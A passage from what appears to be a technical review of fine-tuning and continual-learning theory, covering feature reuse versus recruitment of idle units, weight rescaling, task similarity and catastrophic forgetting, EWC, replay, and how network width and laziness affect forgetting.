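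Lippl and Lindsey describe the ground between these limits with two numbers. The ℓ-order is the percentage by which the penalty rises when $b_d$ rises by 1%. It is 1 for an ℓ1 penalty and 2 for an ℓ2 penalty. Feature dependence is the percentage change when $|a_d|$ rises by 1%, and it runs from 0, where the old feature makes no difference, to −1, where the penalty is inversely proportional to its size. With output weights reset to zero, the formulas give these values for a new-task coefficient of 1:

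| Old coefficient | Fine-tuning: penalty | Fine-tuning: ℓ-order | Fine-tuning: feature dependence | Joint training: added penalty | Joint training: feature dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 2.00 | −1.00 | 0.10 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 1.89 | −0.89 | 0.83 | −0.71 |
| 0.1 | 4.19 | 1.43 | −0.43 | 1.81 | −0.10 |
| 0.01 | 8.62 | 1.23 | −0.23 | 1.98 | −0.01 |

In each row, the ℓ-order and the feature dependence for fine-tuning add up to 1. Lippl and Lindsey call this a conservation law, and they prove it for joint training as well:

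$$\ell\text{-order} + \text{feature dependence} = 1$$

If the old and new coefficients both grow by 1%, the penalty also grows by 1%, so the ℓ-order and the feature dependence, which measure the two coefficients' separate effects, must add up to 1. A network therefore can't have the strongest possible preference both for old features and for using few of them. One sentence in the paper gives a feature dependence near 0 where the ℓ-order is about 2, but it must be near −1 for the two to add up to 1.

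### Choosing a few old features

In the row for an old coefficient of 0.1, fine-tuning still clearly favours the old feature, whose penalty is less than half that of one with a coefficient of 0.01. But the ℓ-order has dropped to 1.43, so the penalty also favours concentrating on a few features. Lippl and Lindsey call this nested feature selection, because the network uses a sparse subset of what it learned before. It would suit a model that has learned many features and now has to do a narrow task. Joint training has almost no range where both preferences hold, because its preference for old features has nearly gone by the time its penalty favours sparsity.

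The regime depends on how large the old weights are compared with what the new task needs, so developers can reach it by multiplying the pretrained weights by a constant before fine-tuning, which Lippl and Lindsey call weight rescaling. In a diagonal network, multiplying the initial weights by 0.32 reduces an old coefficient of 1 to about 0.1. Rescaling makes existing features slower to use, so the network becomes more selective about them, but it doesn't change any feature's direction or add information.

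They tested the theory on data generated by "teacher" networks with known features, which let them control the overlap between tasks. The diagonal networks had 1,000 inputs, 40 of which mattered for the first task, and were trained on 1,024 examples of it. When the second task shared 20 or 30 of its 40 features with the first, both fine-tuning and joint training needed fewer examples than training on the second task alone. Both methods also did better than networks in which only the output weights could change. The second comparison is more informative because it suggests that the networks reused the old features that applied to the second task and added the few new ones it required.

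When the second task needed only a subset of the first task's features, fine-tuning benefited little from needing fewer features until the weights were scaled down, as predicted. Scaling down also made the network rely less on first-task features, which is a disadvantage if the next task needs something other than a subset of them.

Lippl and Lindsey repeated the experiments with two-layer ReLU networks. Each hidden unit in these networks responds to a direction in its input, which training can rotate, and outputs zero when the input's dot product with that direction is negative. The networks reached nested feature selection without rescaling, apparently because a feature that turns even slightly gets a more ℓ1-like penalty. Multiplying the weights by 10 made fine-tuning lazy, and multiplying them by 0.1 removed most of the advantage of old features. Fine-tuning also helped when old and new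 features pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.9. Joint training helped in this case only when examples were scarce, since it needs a separate unit for each direction. Strictly speaking, fine-tuning here modifies the old feature, because the unit's direction changes, and the experiment did not measure how this affected the first task.

The ReLU results deserve less weight as confirmation. The penalty used to explain them assumes that fine-tuning finds the solution closest to the pretrained weights, which only approximates what gradient descent does. Lippl and Lindsey also say that they had seen the nested selection in ReLU networks before they derived the penalty.

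### Rescaling in image networks

To test whether any of this holds in deeper networks, Lippl and Lindsey trained a ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on 98 of the 100 categories in the CIFAR-100 image collection, then fine-tuned it to tell the remaining two apart. Scaling the weights down before fine-tuning improved accuracy. Scaling them by 0.5 also helped, by varying amounts, in all their experiments with convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection.

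Nobody can list the features of a ResNet as one can list the inputs of a diagonal network, so they looked for an indirect sign of nested selection. The participation ratio measures how many dimensions a layer's activations effectively use. From the variances $\lambda_i$ along the principal directions, it is

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The first measure estimates how many dimensions a set of activations uses. It is 10 when ten directions are equally strong and close to 1 when one direction dominates. A second measure estimates how many dimensions two sets of activations share. If fine-tuning selects from old features, the number of dimensions should fall, and nearly all of the remaining ones should come from the pretrained network. This happened in the ResNet only after rescaling.

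A vision transformer, which applies the language-model design to images, already had the same signature at its original scale, and rescaling its weights in either direction reduced accuracy. With smaller weights, it shared fewer dimensions with the pretrained network, possibly because it was learning new features. These results fit the idea that fine-tuning works best near the nested regime. They also mean that the right scaling factor can't be derived from the theory, which doesn't distinguish ResNets from transformers. Sharing dimensions doesn't establish that the networks share features, let alone circuits.

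### What changes when the starting weights are not tiny

Lippl and Lindsey's pretraining starts from almost nothing, which real networks don't do. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, extended the diagonal model to ordinary starting weights. Let $c$ be their overall scale and let $\lambda$ compare the two layers, from −1 when the second layer's weights dominate to 1 when the first layer's do. The quantity $|a_d| + \gamma^2$ in the fine-tuning penalty then becomes

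$$(1+\lambda)\left(c + \sqrt{c^2 + a_d^2}\right) + \gamma^2$$

If $c$ or $\gamma$ is very large, this quantity is large whether or not the feature mattered before. Fine-tuning is then lazy and gains nothing from pretraining, even though pretraining succeeded at its own task. If $\lambda$ is close to −1 and $\gamma$ is small, the quantity is small for old and new features alike, so the network learns richly but has little preference for features from pretraining. With tiny $c$, a large first layer gives lazy reuse, and intermediate settings give nested selection. A $\lambda$ of −0.9 has the same effect as cutting every old coefficient tenfold, so setting the balance of weights before pretraining can replace rescaling them afterwards.

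The conservation law also weakens once the starting weights matter. They set a scale of their own, and the ℓ-order and feature dependence then add up to between 1 and 2. The sum is exactly 1 only when the starting weights vanish and the output weights are reset to zero. A sum of 2 is the worst case, with no preference for old features or sparsity. No setting gives a sum below 1, so the tradeoff still holds as a lower bound.

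The best regime depends on how many features the second task shares with the first. In Anguita and colleagues' calculations, lazy reuse worked best when the two tasks used identical features, the rich regime with little dependence on pretraining worked best when they shared none, and nested selection worked best when the second task needed only some of the first task's features. If pretraining had too little data to learn its features accurately, a smaller first layer could help even when the tasks used identical features, because the network could still correct them.

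Experiments broadly support this. Anguita and colleagues pretrained ResNets on 98 image categories and fine-tuned them on two, with fifty random choices of categories. Smaller starting weights in the earlier layers improved fine-tuning, and larger weights overall made it worse. Smaller weights in the earlier layers also helped when the second task was less similar, reading house-number digits from the SVHN collection. Some individual scale factors ranked inconsistently, but the differences between them were not statistically significant. A small transformer trained on modular arithmetic also generally did better with smaller starting weights in its first layer. After learning the moduli 33, 145 and 194, it had more difficulty adapting to new ones such as 49 and 127, which share no prime factor with them.

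### When old features mislead

A preference for old features helps only if the features are relevant and pretraining learned them properly. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, worked out both conditions for very wide networks. In their simplest case, the network is linear, each task depends on one direction in the input, and training on the second task changes only the output weights. If pretraining has unlimited data, the remaining error on the second task is

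$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\nu)\left[1 - \alpha^2 + \frac{\alpha^2}{(1+\chi\nu)^2}\right]$$

Here $\nu$ is the number of second-task examples divided by the number of input dimensions, $\alpha$ is the alignment between the two directions, and $\chi$ is how strongly pretraining amplified the first direction. Without pretraining, the error is $1 - \nu$. With half as many examples as dimensions and $\chi = 4$, pretraining reduces the error from 0.5 to 0.06 if the directions are identical and to 0.39 if their alignment is 0.5, but makes no difference if they are at right angles.

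Old features never hurt in this idealised case, but they can when pretraining data is limited, because the network also amplifies accidental patterns in its sample and is then biased towards them on the second task. This bias reduces the number of examples needed when the old features are good, but it also makes bad features harder to replace. Lauditi and colleagues found this negative transfer in nonlinear networks too, where letting the features change again during the second task was often better.

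In a different extension, *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) starts with a network that has learned $m$ features perfectly and has one spare unit with tiny weights. The new task needs all $m$ features and one more. The output weights adjust almost instantly, while the hidden weights move slowly. The spare unit gets a large output weight straight away, which multiplies the gradient on its hidden weights. Its direction then changes much faster than those of the old units, although the argument about products suggests it would learn last. In the limit of a vanishingly small spare unit, the old units don't move at all.

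So gradient descent is biased against small features only when both weights in the product are small and grow together. In Boursier and Flammarion's setting, the network can learn the missing feature from a number of examples proportional to the input dimension, however many features it already has. Learning everything from scratch would take roughly at least $m$ times as many.

While the new feature forms, the output weights of the old features first move away from their correct values to compensate for the missing one. They return only as the new unit starts to compute the missing feature. A researcher who measured components halfway through could easily conclude that the network had solved the task by reuse.

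Ordinary fine-tuning, with one learning rate for all layers, did much worse in their simulation with 20 old features, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 examples. It fitted the training data almost perfectly but distorted the old features and generalised poorly. Training the output weights first and then everything else only delayed the damage. The proof assumes a single new feature at right angles to all the old ones, and old features that are already exactly right. The simulations relaxed the first of these conditions.

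### From two layers to many

The basic argument carries over loosely to deeper networks. The gradient on a weight depends on the activations arriving from earlier layers and on the later weights along its path to the output, so a path that is already strong at every step gets larger updates than one that is weak throughout. Much else doesn't carry over, because a diagonal network receives its features as inputs instead of learning to compute them, and those features can't overlap as they do in superposition. The penalties also describe the solution after training has removed all error on the new task, but developers often stop fine-tuning earlier.

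Perhaps the most important difference for language models is that they usually keep their output layer through fine-tuning, while most of the theory assumes fresh output weights for the second task. Fresh weights protect old features that the task doesn't need. In a language model, the old features remain connected, so from the first step training pushes against those that interfere with the new answers, as it did with the feature that started at $u = v = 1$.

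## How task similarity decides between old units and idle ones

Giving the second task new output weights doesn't protect the features learned on the first, because training also changes the layers below the output. It may alter the units that the first task relies on, or leave them alone and use idle ones instead, and task similarity strongly affects which happens. In several settings, the network forgets most at an intermediate degree of similarity, rather than when the tasks have nothing in common.

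### Animals, vehicles and two opposite results

The pattern first drew attention in image-recognition networks. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) reports two experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, with results that seemed to conflict. In one, a network learned to distinguish two kinds of object, such as ships and trucks, and then learned a second pair of categories. It forgot less when the second pair were also objects than when they were animals. In the other, the network first learned four categories at once, two of animals and two of objects, and then trained on a new pair of objects. It forgot the old object categories more than the old animal ones.

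Ramasesh and colleagues argued that how much a second task damages the first depends on how similarly the network represents them. Training a network only to separate ships from trucks does not push it to represent animals differently from vehicles. Any second task then overlaps with the first, and a less similar task does more damage. A network that has also learned to classify animals already represents them separately from objects, so further training on one group does less harm to the other.

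They made the argument exact for a network whose features $g_\mu$ stay frozen after the first task, so that only the output weights change. One step of training on new examples $x'$ changes the output for an old example $x$ by

$$\Delta f(x) = -\eta \sum_{x'} \Theta(x,x')\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x')}, \qquad \Theta(x,x') = \sum_\mu g_\mu(x)\,g_\mu(x')$$

Forgetting requires both overlap between the old and new examples and error on the new ones. The overlap $\Theta$ is large when two examples activate the same features. If they share no features, the overlap is zero and the old answers don't change. If the tasks are identical, the slope of the loss is already close to zero because there is little left to learn.

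To test this, Ramasesh and colleagues added a third category, "other", to the first task and filled it with pictures from categories that neither task used. This encouraged the network to represent unfamiliar pictures differently, and it forgot less. They also blended the images and labels of the first task with those of a dissimilar second task in varying proportions, and forgetting was greatest at intermediate proportions. But a model with frozen features can't show whether old units change or idle ones become active.

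### A student with one unit to spare

Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, found the same peak in a network small enough to describe exactly. In this setup, each task has its own teacher, a fixed network that labels random inputs. A second network, the student, learns to produce the same labels. The researchers choose each teacher's weights, so they know which features the task needs.

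In the simplest version, each of two teachers has one hidden unit and the student has two. The student's output is

$$\hat y = \sum_{k=1}^{2} h_k\, g\!\left(\frac{w_k\cdot x}{\sqrt D}\right)$$

where $x$ has $D$ entries, $w_k$ holds the incoming weights of unit $k$, $g$ is an S-shaped function and $h_k$ is an output weight. Both tasks use the same $w_k$, but each has its own pair of output weights, called a head, and training on one task leaves the other's head untouched. The student could therefore solve both tasks perfectly by using one unit for each, and any forgetting must come from changes in $w_k$.

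Task similarity is the overlap between the two teachers' incoming weights:

$$V = \frac{1}{D}\,w^{(1)}\cdot w^{(2)}$$

With weights of standard length, $V$ is the cosine of the angle between the teachers, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Negative values add nothing new, since the student can flip the sign of an output weight. For very large $D$, the student's progress depends only on its output weights and a few overlaps like $V$, and Lee, Goldt and Saxe derived equations for how these quantities change. Simulations with 10,000 inputs closely matched the equations. Forgetting, the rise in first-task error since the switch, was greatest at intermediate $V$.

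Lee and colleagues tracked each of the student's units in their 2022 follow-up, which introduced the choice between re-use and activation. When training switched to the second teacher, one unit was lined up with the first teacher and the other was close to zero.

When $V$ is 0, the old unit shifts slightly after the switch and then returns, while the idle unit grows to full size and lines up with the second teacher. This is recruitment, and the student keeps most of its performance on the first task.

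When $V$ is 1, the old unit already computes what the second task needs. It still moves at first, presumably because the new head starts with arbitrary weights and the early errors disturb everything, but then it settles back. The idle unit changes briefly but stays idle. First-task error jumps and then levels off fairly low, so the outcome is close to pure reuse.

At intermediate $V$, the old unit turns part of the way towards the second teacher, and the idle unit supplies part of what is missing. The first head is still fitted to the old unit's original direction, so the student makes errors on the first task. This is modification, even though the student had a whole spare unit.

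The product rule from the diagonal networks helps explain why. The gradient on $w_k$ is proportional to $h_k$, so a unit hardly turns until the new head gives it weight. At $V = 0$, the old unit's output is uncorrelated with the new target, so gradient descent does not consistently increase its new output weight. At $V = 0.5$, the correlation is 0.48, and the new head starts to use the old unit, which strengthens the gradient that turns it. Lee and colleagues found that, just after the switch, the old unit changed faster and the idle one grew more slowly at higher $V$.

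The damage from turning the old unit runs the other way. If it turned all the way to the second teacher while the first head stayed fixed, the first-task error (half the mean squared difference) would be

$$\epsilon = \frac13 - \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{V}{2}$$

for the version of $g$ used in these calculations. That is 0.33 at $V = 0$, 0.17 at 0.5, 0.04 at 0.9 and zero at 1. A student that answered zero to every input would also score 0.17, so at $V = 0.5$ complete modification would be about as bad as never having learned the task. The pull on the old unit rises with similarity while the cost of moving it falls, and forgetting is worst where both are substantial. Lee and colleagues call this the Maslow's hammer hypothesis, after the psychologist Abraham Maslow's remark about people who own only a hammer and treat everything as a nail.

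The halfway solution can also hurt the second task. Lee, Goldt and Saxe found that students learned faster just after the switch when the tasks were more similar, but every student then reached a plateau, and only those whose teachers were nearly unrelated escaped it. The others stayed stuck on a task they would have learned without trouble from random weights.

### From equations to pictures of clothes

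Lee and colleagues looked for the same trade-off in a network with eight hidden units, trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. It first learned to tell T-shirts from sandals. The second task blended each of those pictures $x^{(1)}$ with a picture $x^{(2)}$ of a pullover or a sneaker:

$$x = \alpha x^{(1)} + (1-\alpha)\,x^{(2)}$$

They blended the labels in the same way, so $\alpha = 1$ means more training on the first task and $\alpha = 0$ means training on an entirely new task. Error on the first task was again highest at intermediate values of $\alpha$.

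To find out which units each task used, they ablated the units one at a time and took the rise in test error as the importance score $I_i$ of unit $i$. At the switch, one or two units dominated. They then combined the scores for the first task, taken at the switch, with those for the second task, taken at the end:

$$I^{1}\cdot I^{2} = \sum_i I_i^{1} I_i^{2}$$

This number is high when the same units matter for both tasks. It generally rose with $\alpha$, as it had with $V$ in the student.

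So similar tasks tend to rely on the same units, at least in a small network. The scores can't distinguish reuse from modification, though, because a unit may stay important while its weights change. Blending also changes inputs and labels together, and even at $\alpha = 0$ both tasks require telling tops from shoes.

### Networks without an idle unit

The hypothesis assumes that the first task leaves some units specialised and others idle. Lee and colleagues found that this held across different activation functions, network sizes and noise levels. But *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (Jarvis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) showed that this split depends strongly on the starting weights.

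In their explanation, the units compete to fit the data. In a linear network, $h^2 - \lVert w\rVert^2$ stays constant for each unit during training, and a unit that starts with a large output weight $h$ and small incoming weights $w$ learns faster. If it fits the data before the other unit has learned much, no error remains for the slower unit to learn from, and the network specialises. If the two units start out evenly matched, both learn part of the task.

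Jarvis and colleagues found that in networks that don't specialise, the peak disappears and forgetting falls as the tasks become more alike. This makes sense if these networks have no idle units to take on the most dissimilar tasks. The finding qualifies the original result and reconciles the peak with the older view that forgetting always grows with dissimilarity.

### Holding old weights in place

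Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to weights that mattered for an earlier task. If $L_B$ is the ordinary loss on task B and $a_i$ is the value that weight $\theta_i$ had after task A, training on task B minimises

$$L_B + \tfrac12\,\lambda\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - a_i)^2$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $F_i$ is the Fisher information of the weight, an average squared slope that measures how sensitive the network's answers on task A are to that weight. With $\lambda = 100$, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss if $F_i$ is 1, but only 0.0005 if $F_i$ is 0.001. In the two-unit student, the first head barely uses the idle unit, so that unit's weights have a Fisher information near zero. The penalty therefore holds the old unit's weights close to their task A values but barely restricts the idle unit's weights.

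As expected, Lee and colleagues found that a stronger penalty generally reduced forgetting, and that more similar tasks needed a higher $\lambda$ before the penalty had much effect. At $\lambda = 10{,}000$, the error curves for different levels of similarity had nearly merged, because the student learned the second teacher with its idle unit, almost from scratch. Identical teachers were the exception, since the old unit was already correct and the student could keep using it unchanged. EWC at this strength protects the first task but removes most of the benefit of having learned a similar one.

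EWC works less well when the network has no idle units. Jarvis and colleagues found that it worked better with starting weights that made the network specialise. In larger image networks, where single units are harder to follow, Ramasesh and colleagues found that EWC mainly reduced changes in the layers nearest the output. Most forgetting also took place in those layers, and resetting them to their values from before the second task restored much of the accuracy on the first.

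### Replaying old examples

Replay mixes examples of the old task into training on the new one. Lee and colleagues inserted single examples from the first teacher at regular intervals. More frequent replay reduced forgetting, and when the teachers were identical or unrelated, the student kept improving at the first task. Intermediate similarity remained the worst case even at the highest rate of replay, and in that case a strong EWC penalty worked better than replay.

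At intermediate similarity, a student reset to random weights and trained on both tasks together reached lower error on both than one that continued from the first task's weights with replay. The paper calls the continuing student's disadvantage "catastrophic slowing." When the teachers were identical or unrelated, keeping the old weights was clearly better.

The timing of replay may matter as much as the amount. In *Optimal Protocols for Continual Learning via Statistical Physics and Control Theory*, Mori, Sarao Mannelli and Mignacco (2024) calculated which task the same kind of student should train on at each moment after the switch. Without replay, intermediate similarity was again the worst case. With the best schedule, which trains on the new task alone before bringing the old one back, forgetting was lowest at intermediate similarity. Regular interleaving, which the earlier experiments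 used, was worse than this schedule. The difficulty of intermediate tasks therefore depends on the training schedule as well as the tasks. Calculating the exact optimum requires equations that nobody has for a large network, but a simplified version of the schedule also worked on Fashion-MNIST.

*Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning* (2025) also links the best rehearsal schedule to task similarity. In its model, mixing old and new examples works better when the tasks are similar, and revisiting the old tasks after learning the new one works better when they differ.

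### What similarity means on real data

$V$ compares only the features that two teachers use. Real tasks can also share their inputs or outputs, or combine the same features in different ways. Lee, Goldt and Saxe give the example of sorting handwritten digits first by whether they are odd or even, then by whether they are greater than 4. Both tasks could use the same features with different output weights. Counting blue squares and then red circles needs different features, but both tasks could use the same output weights.

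Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, separated the two kinds of similarity in a network with a single layer of weights and one output layer for both tasks. In this model, hidden variables generate both the inputs and the targets. The correlation $\rho_a$ measures how similarly the two tasks turn those variables into inputs, and $\rho_b$ does the same for outputs. On average,

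$$\text{transfer} = \rho_a(2\rho_b - \rho_a), \qquad \text{retention} = 1 - \rho_a^2(\rho_a^2 - 2\rho_a\rho_b + 1)$$

Transfer is the head start that training on the first task gives the network on the second. Retention is 1 if learning the second task leaves the error on the first unchanged, 0 if that error returns to its untrained level, and negative if it rises above that level.

| Input similarity $\rho_a$ | Output similarity $\rho_b$ | Transfer | Retention |
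|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The first three rows show the familiar peak. When the outputs match, the loss is $\rho_a^2(1-\rho_a)^2$, which reaches a maximum of only 0.06 at $\rho_a = 0.5$. Familiar inputs that need new outputs are far more harmful, with a loss of up to 2. Separate heads would remove much of the conflict between old and new outputs, but language models usually lack them.

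Hiratani's network has no hidden units to recruit, yet it shows a peak at intermediate similarity. Such a peak in a large network is therefore not enough to show that a trade-off between old and idle units produced it. In Hiratani's network, a penalty based on the full Fisher matrix preserved the first task at every level of similarity, but EWC, which keeps only one number per weight, was much less reliable.

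Masip and colleagues describe the conflict one feature at a time. In their model, a feature that is inactive during the second task receives no gradient, and a feature that both tasks use in the same way stays stable. Training on the second task damages features that stay active but now indicate a different answer, or none. They saw signs of this in a vision transformer that learned five pairs of CIFAR-10 categories in turn. Its most important features stayed active throughout, but their relevance to the answer changed a lot, and accuracy on earlier pairs fell.

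The kind of novelty also affects which layers change, because a layer learns only when it receives both activity from below and error from above. Bindra and Panwar (2026), in *Novelty geometry, plasticity locus, and interference in hierarchical neural networks*, measured this in linear networks trained from small weights. When only the input was new, 99.9% of the squared gradient was in the first layer, and when only the kind of output was new, 99.8% was in the last. When both were new, the gradients were over 10,000 times smaller than when both were familiar, so a deep network may take a long time to start learning.

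Bindra and Panwar also calculated the overlap $\Theta$ layer by layer before any training on the new items. In a ResNet-18, it correlated at 0.94 with the later shift in the network's predictions for old classes (measured by KL divergence) across different choices of which block of layers to train. This is encouraging for predicting forgetting, and it supports the early suspicion that similarity has to be measured inside the network.

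Studies that measure task similarity from outside the network disagree about how it affects forgetting. *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) counted the classes two tasks shared and found that forgetting rose steadily as the overlap shrank. The target task came after four others, so idle capacity may have been scarce by then. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) also found a steady rise, but it varied the second task from identical to the first to fully reversed. The halfway task is a compromise between those extremes, so the little harm it did is unsurprising. In reinforcement learning, *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found no significant effect of similarity on its own and suggests that similarity interacts with task complexity.

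### Lumpers and splitters

People face a similar trade-off. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) taught about 300 people where six plants belonged on a ring in summer and in winter. A fixed rule linked the two seasons, such as the winter position always being 120° clockwise from the summer one. Participants then learned six new plants, for which the rule was the same, shifted by 30° or shifted by 180°, before being tested on the first six. The researchers also ran a two-layer linear network through each participant's trials in the same order.

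After a 30° shift, the networks learned the new rule quickly but then wrongly applied it to the old plants. They represented both sets of plants in the same two dimensions of the hidden layer, so training had modified the existing representation. After a 180° shift, learning stalled at first. The networks then represented the new plants in two other dimensions, at right angles to the first two, and kept the old rule.

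People also misapplied the new rule more often after the small shift than after the large one, but they varied much more than the networks did. Among those with the 30° shift who learned the second task, 47.5% then applied the new rule to the old plants. Holton and colleagues call these people lumpers and those who returned to the old rule splitters. When the new plants first appeared, lumpers' accuracy dropped by 6 percentage points and splitters' by 21. Splitters remembered individual summer positions more accurately (67% against 60%).

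Three levels of similarity are too few to locate a peak, and similar errors don't prove that brains and networks share a mechanism. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, however, reports a compatible result, with interference in both brains and a network model when two tasks relied on similar but not identical dimensions. Holton and colleagues imitated both groups of people by changing only the size of a network's starting weights. Small weights (rich training) produced lumpers, and large ones (lazy training) produced splitters.

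## How spare capacity and network width matter

The two-unit student kept its first task best when an idle unit could learn an unrelated second one. A bigger network has more idle units, so it might forget less. Some experiments found that it does, while others found that width makes hardly any difference. Networks also forget earlier tasks while much of their capacity is unused.

### Enough room, and still forgetting

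In *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2021) trained networks of different widths on several tasks in turn, using two benchmarks. Rotated MNIST has five tasks, each showing handwritten digits at a different angle from 0° to 90°. The other benchmark divides the 100 categories of CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks of five categories each. For comparison, they also trained networks of each width on all the tasks at once.

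| Benchmark | Width | Accuracy after training on all tasks together | Final accuracy after training on tasks in turn | Average drop from a task's best accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 32 units | 91.2% | 65.9% | 36.9 |
| Rotated MNIST | 2,048 units | 94.0% | 75.2% | 26.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 81.4% | 47.1% | 37.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 times standard | 84.8% | 59.7% | 29.4 |

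The narrowest network had room for all five rotations, since it reached 91.2% when it learned them together. Making it 64 times wider reduced forgetting, but most of the gap between learning the rotations together and learning them one at a time remained. Adding layers did not help and sometimes made forgetting worse.

Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that capacity alone can't explain forgetting, because two networks that can express the same functions may forget different amounts. Suppose a linear model has two inputs, each with its own weight, and task 1 uses only the first input while task 2 uses only the second. Training on task 2 then doesn't affect task 1. If both inputs instead pass through one hidden unit, the output is $v(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$, and both tasks depend on $v$. Suppose training on task 1 ends with $v = w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$, and task 2 requires an output of 2 when $x_2 = 1$.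 Training on task 2 raises $w_2$ to 1.25 and $v$ to 1.60. This changes the task 1 output for $x_1 = 1$ from 1 to 1.60, even though $w_1$ stays the same.

Width seems to reduce this kind of interference by changing the directions of the updates. A small gradient step on task 2 changes the loss on task 1 by about $-\eta\,\nabla L_1\cdot\nabla L_2$, which is zero if the gradients are at right angles. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that the angle between different tasks' gradients was closer to 90° in wider networks.

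### Why the studies of width disagreed

Ramasesh and colleagues had earlier varied the width of three kinds of image network on CIFAR-10. Wider networks did better on each task, but the percentage drop on the first task hardly changed. One difference between the studies is that Ramasesh and colleagues trained for 30 passes through the data on each task, enough for perfect accuracy on the training examples, while Mirzadeh and colleagues trained for five.

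In *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023) found that forgetting fell steadily with width in small two-layer networks. In deeper image networks, it fell with width only if training on each task was short. When they trained the deeper networks to convergence, width made no difference, and the weights moved a long way even at widths beyond those in practical use. They think the benefit after short training was mostly an illusion, because a network that never reaches high accuracy has less accuracy to lose. But the wider networks in the table above also learned each new task slightly better than the narrow ones, so poor learning can't explain that result.

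Graldi and colleagues offer a better explanation by separating width from laziness. Their networks divide the final output by a factor $\gamma$. The larger this factor, the more the hidden units have to change to produce a given answer. In a two-layer network with $N$ hidden units, each unit's activity changes during training by an amount that scales as

$$\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The usual scaling, called the neural tangent parameterisation, sets $\gamma$ to 1. Each unit then changes less as the network gets wider, because the change in the output is spread over more units. Going from 64 to 4,096 units cuts each unit's change about eightfold. The maximal update parameterisation (μP) instead sets $\gamma = \gamma_0\sqrt{N}$, so the change depends on $\gamma_0$, not on width. Training is lazy when $\gamma_0$ is near 0 and rich when it is 1.

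They tested both scalings on Split-CIFAR10, which divides the ten CIFAR-10 categories into five tasks of two. Wider networks forgot less under the usual scaling but not under μP with $\gamma_0 = 1$. Longer training under the usual scaling changed the features more, increased forgetting and reduced the benefit of width. This fits both Ramasesh's and Wenger's results.

They then varied $\gamma_0$. At low values, features hardly changed from task to task and forgetting was low. Above a threshold, features changed much more, forgetting rose steeply and extra width did not help. Accuracy across all five tasks was best at a $\gamma_0$ of about 0.1, whatever the width, because the network learned each task less well at smaller values and forgot too much afterwards at larger ones. When the network instead learned all ten categories together, higher $\gamma_0$ and greater width both kept improving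 accuracy.

Graldi and colleagues conclude that width reduces forgetting only when it makes training lazier, but one of their results complicates this. Below the threshold, wider networks forgot less even at a fixed $\gamma_0$, which should hold laziness constant, and their features showed no matching change. They leave this result unexplained. It may be safer to say that width reduces forgetting when training is lazy, and that under the usual scaling, width is also one cause of the laziness.

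The same argument may explain why depth doesn't help, since under both scalings a deeper network changes its features more. In a preliminary test with a scaling that corrects for depth, adding layers left forgetting about the same.

The threshold depends on how similar the tasks are. Graldi and colleagues varied similarity by scrambling part of each MNIST image, with a different rearrangement of pixels for each task. The more pixels they left in place, the less the features changed at a given $\gamma_0$. Forgetting therefore began to rise steeply at a higher $\gamma_0$ when the tasks were more similar. The best $\gamma_0$ also moved towards 1, so dissimilar tasks need lazier training. The paper's introduction describes the opposite shift, but its experiments and abstract support this one.

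### When the first task works like pretraining

Rich training and low forgetting went together in one setting, where Graldi and colleagues split TinyImageNet, a larger image collection, into tasks with as many as 40 categories each. With tasks this varied, forgetting first rose and then fell as $\gamma_0$ increased. The network formed its features during the first task and hardly changed them afterwards, presumably because they already suited the later tasks. Wider networks forgot less and performed better overall in this setting.

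Large language models may be in a similar position after pretraining. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) summarises earlier work in which larger pretrained models forgot less, possibly because their internal representations were more orthogonal. In *A Deafening Silence* (2026), forgetting in the Pythia family of open models fell from 3.1 nats (a unit of prediction loss) at 160 million parameters to 0.10 nats at 12 billion.

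But the larger models kept forgetting as fine-tuning continued. Between 40 million and 160 million tokens (word fragments), forgetting rose from 0.238 to 0.305 nats in a model with 6.9 billion parameters and from 0.044 to 0.076 nats in one with 12 billion. The two runs used different learning rates, so the change within each model is more informative than the difference between them. In *RL's Razor* (2025), models of every size lost a good deal of their earlier ability in reaching high accuracy on a set of science questions. Larger models seem to forget less for a given amount of further training, but they still lose earlier ability when they make a large gain on a new task.

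### New features in a crowded layer

Counting idle units measures a layer's spare capacity if each feature has its own unit. Under superposition, a layer may have no free direction left even though many of its units are inactive on any given input. A new feature then has to overlap with old ones.

Suppose an old feature has length 1 and lies at right angles to all the others, so its allocated capacity is 1. Training then adds a new feature of the same length that has a cosine of 0.3 with the old one. The old feature's capacity falls to $1/(1+0.3^2)$, or 0.92, and ten such additions would reduce it to 0.53. Later layers that read the old feature pick up a false signal of 0.3 whenever one of the new features is fully active. Recruitment can therefore disturb an old task without changing the weights that produce the old task's features, provided the new features are sometimes active on that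 task's inputs.

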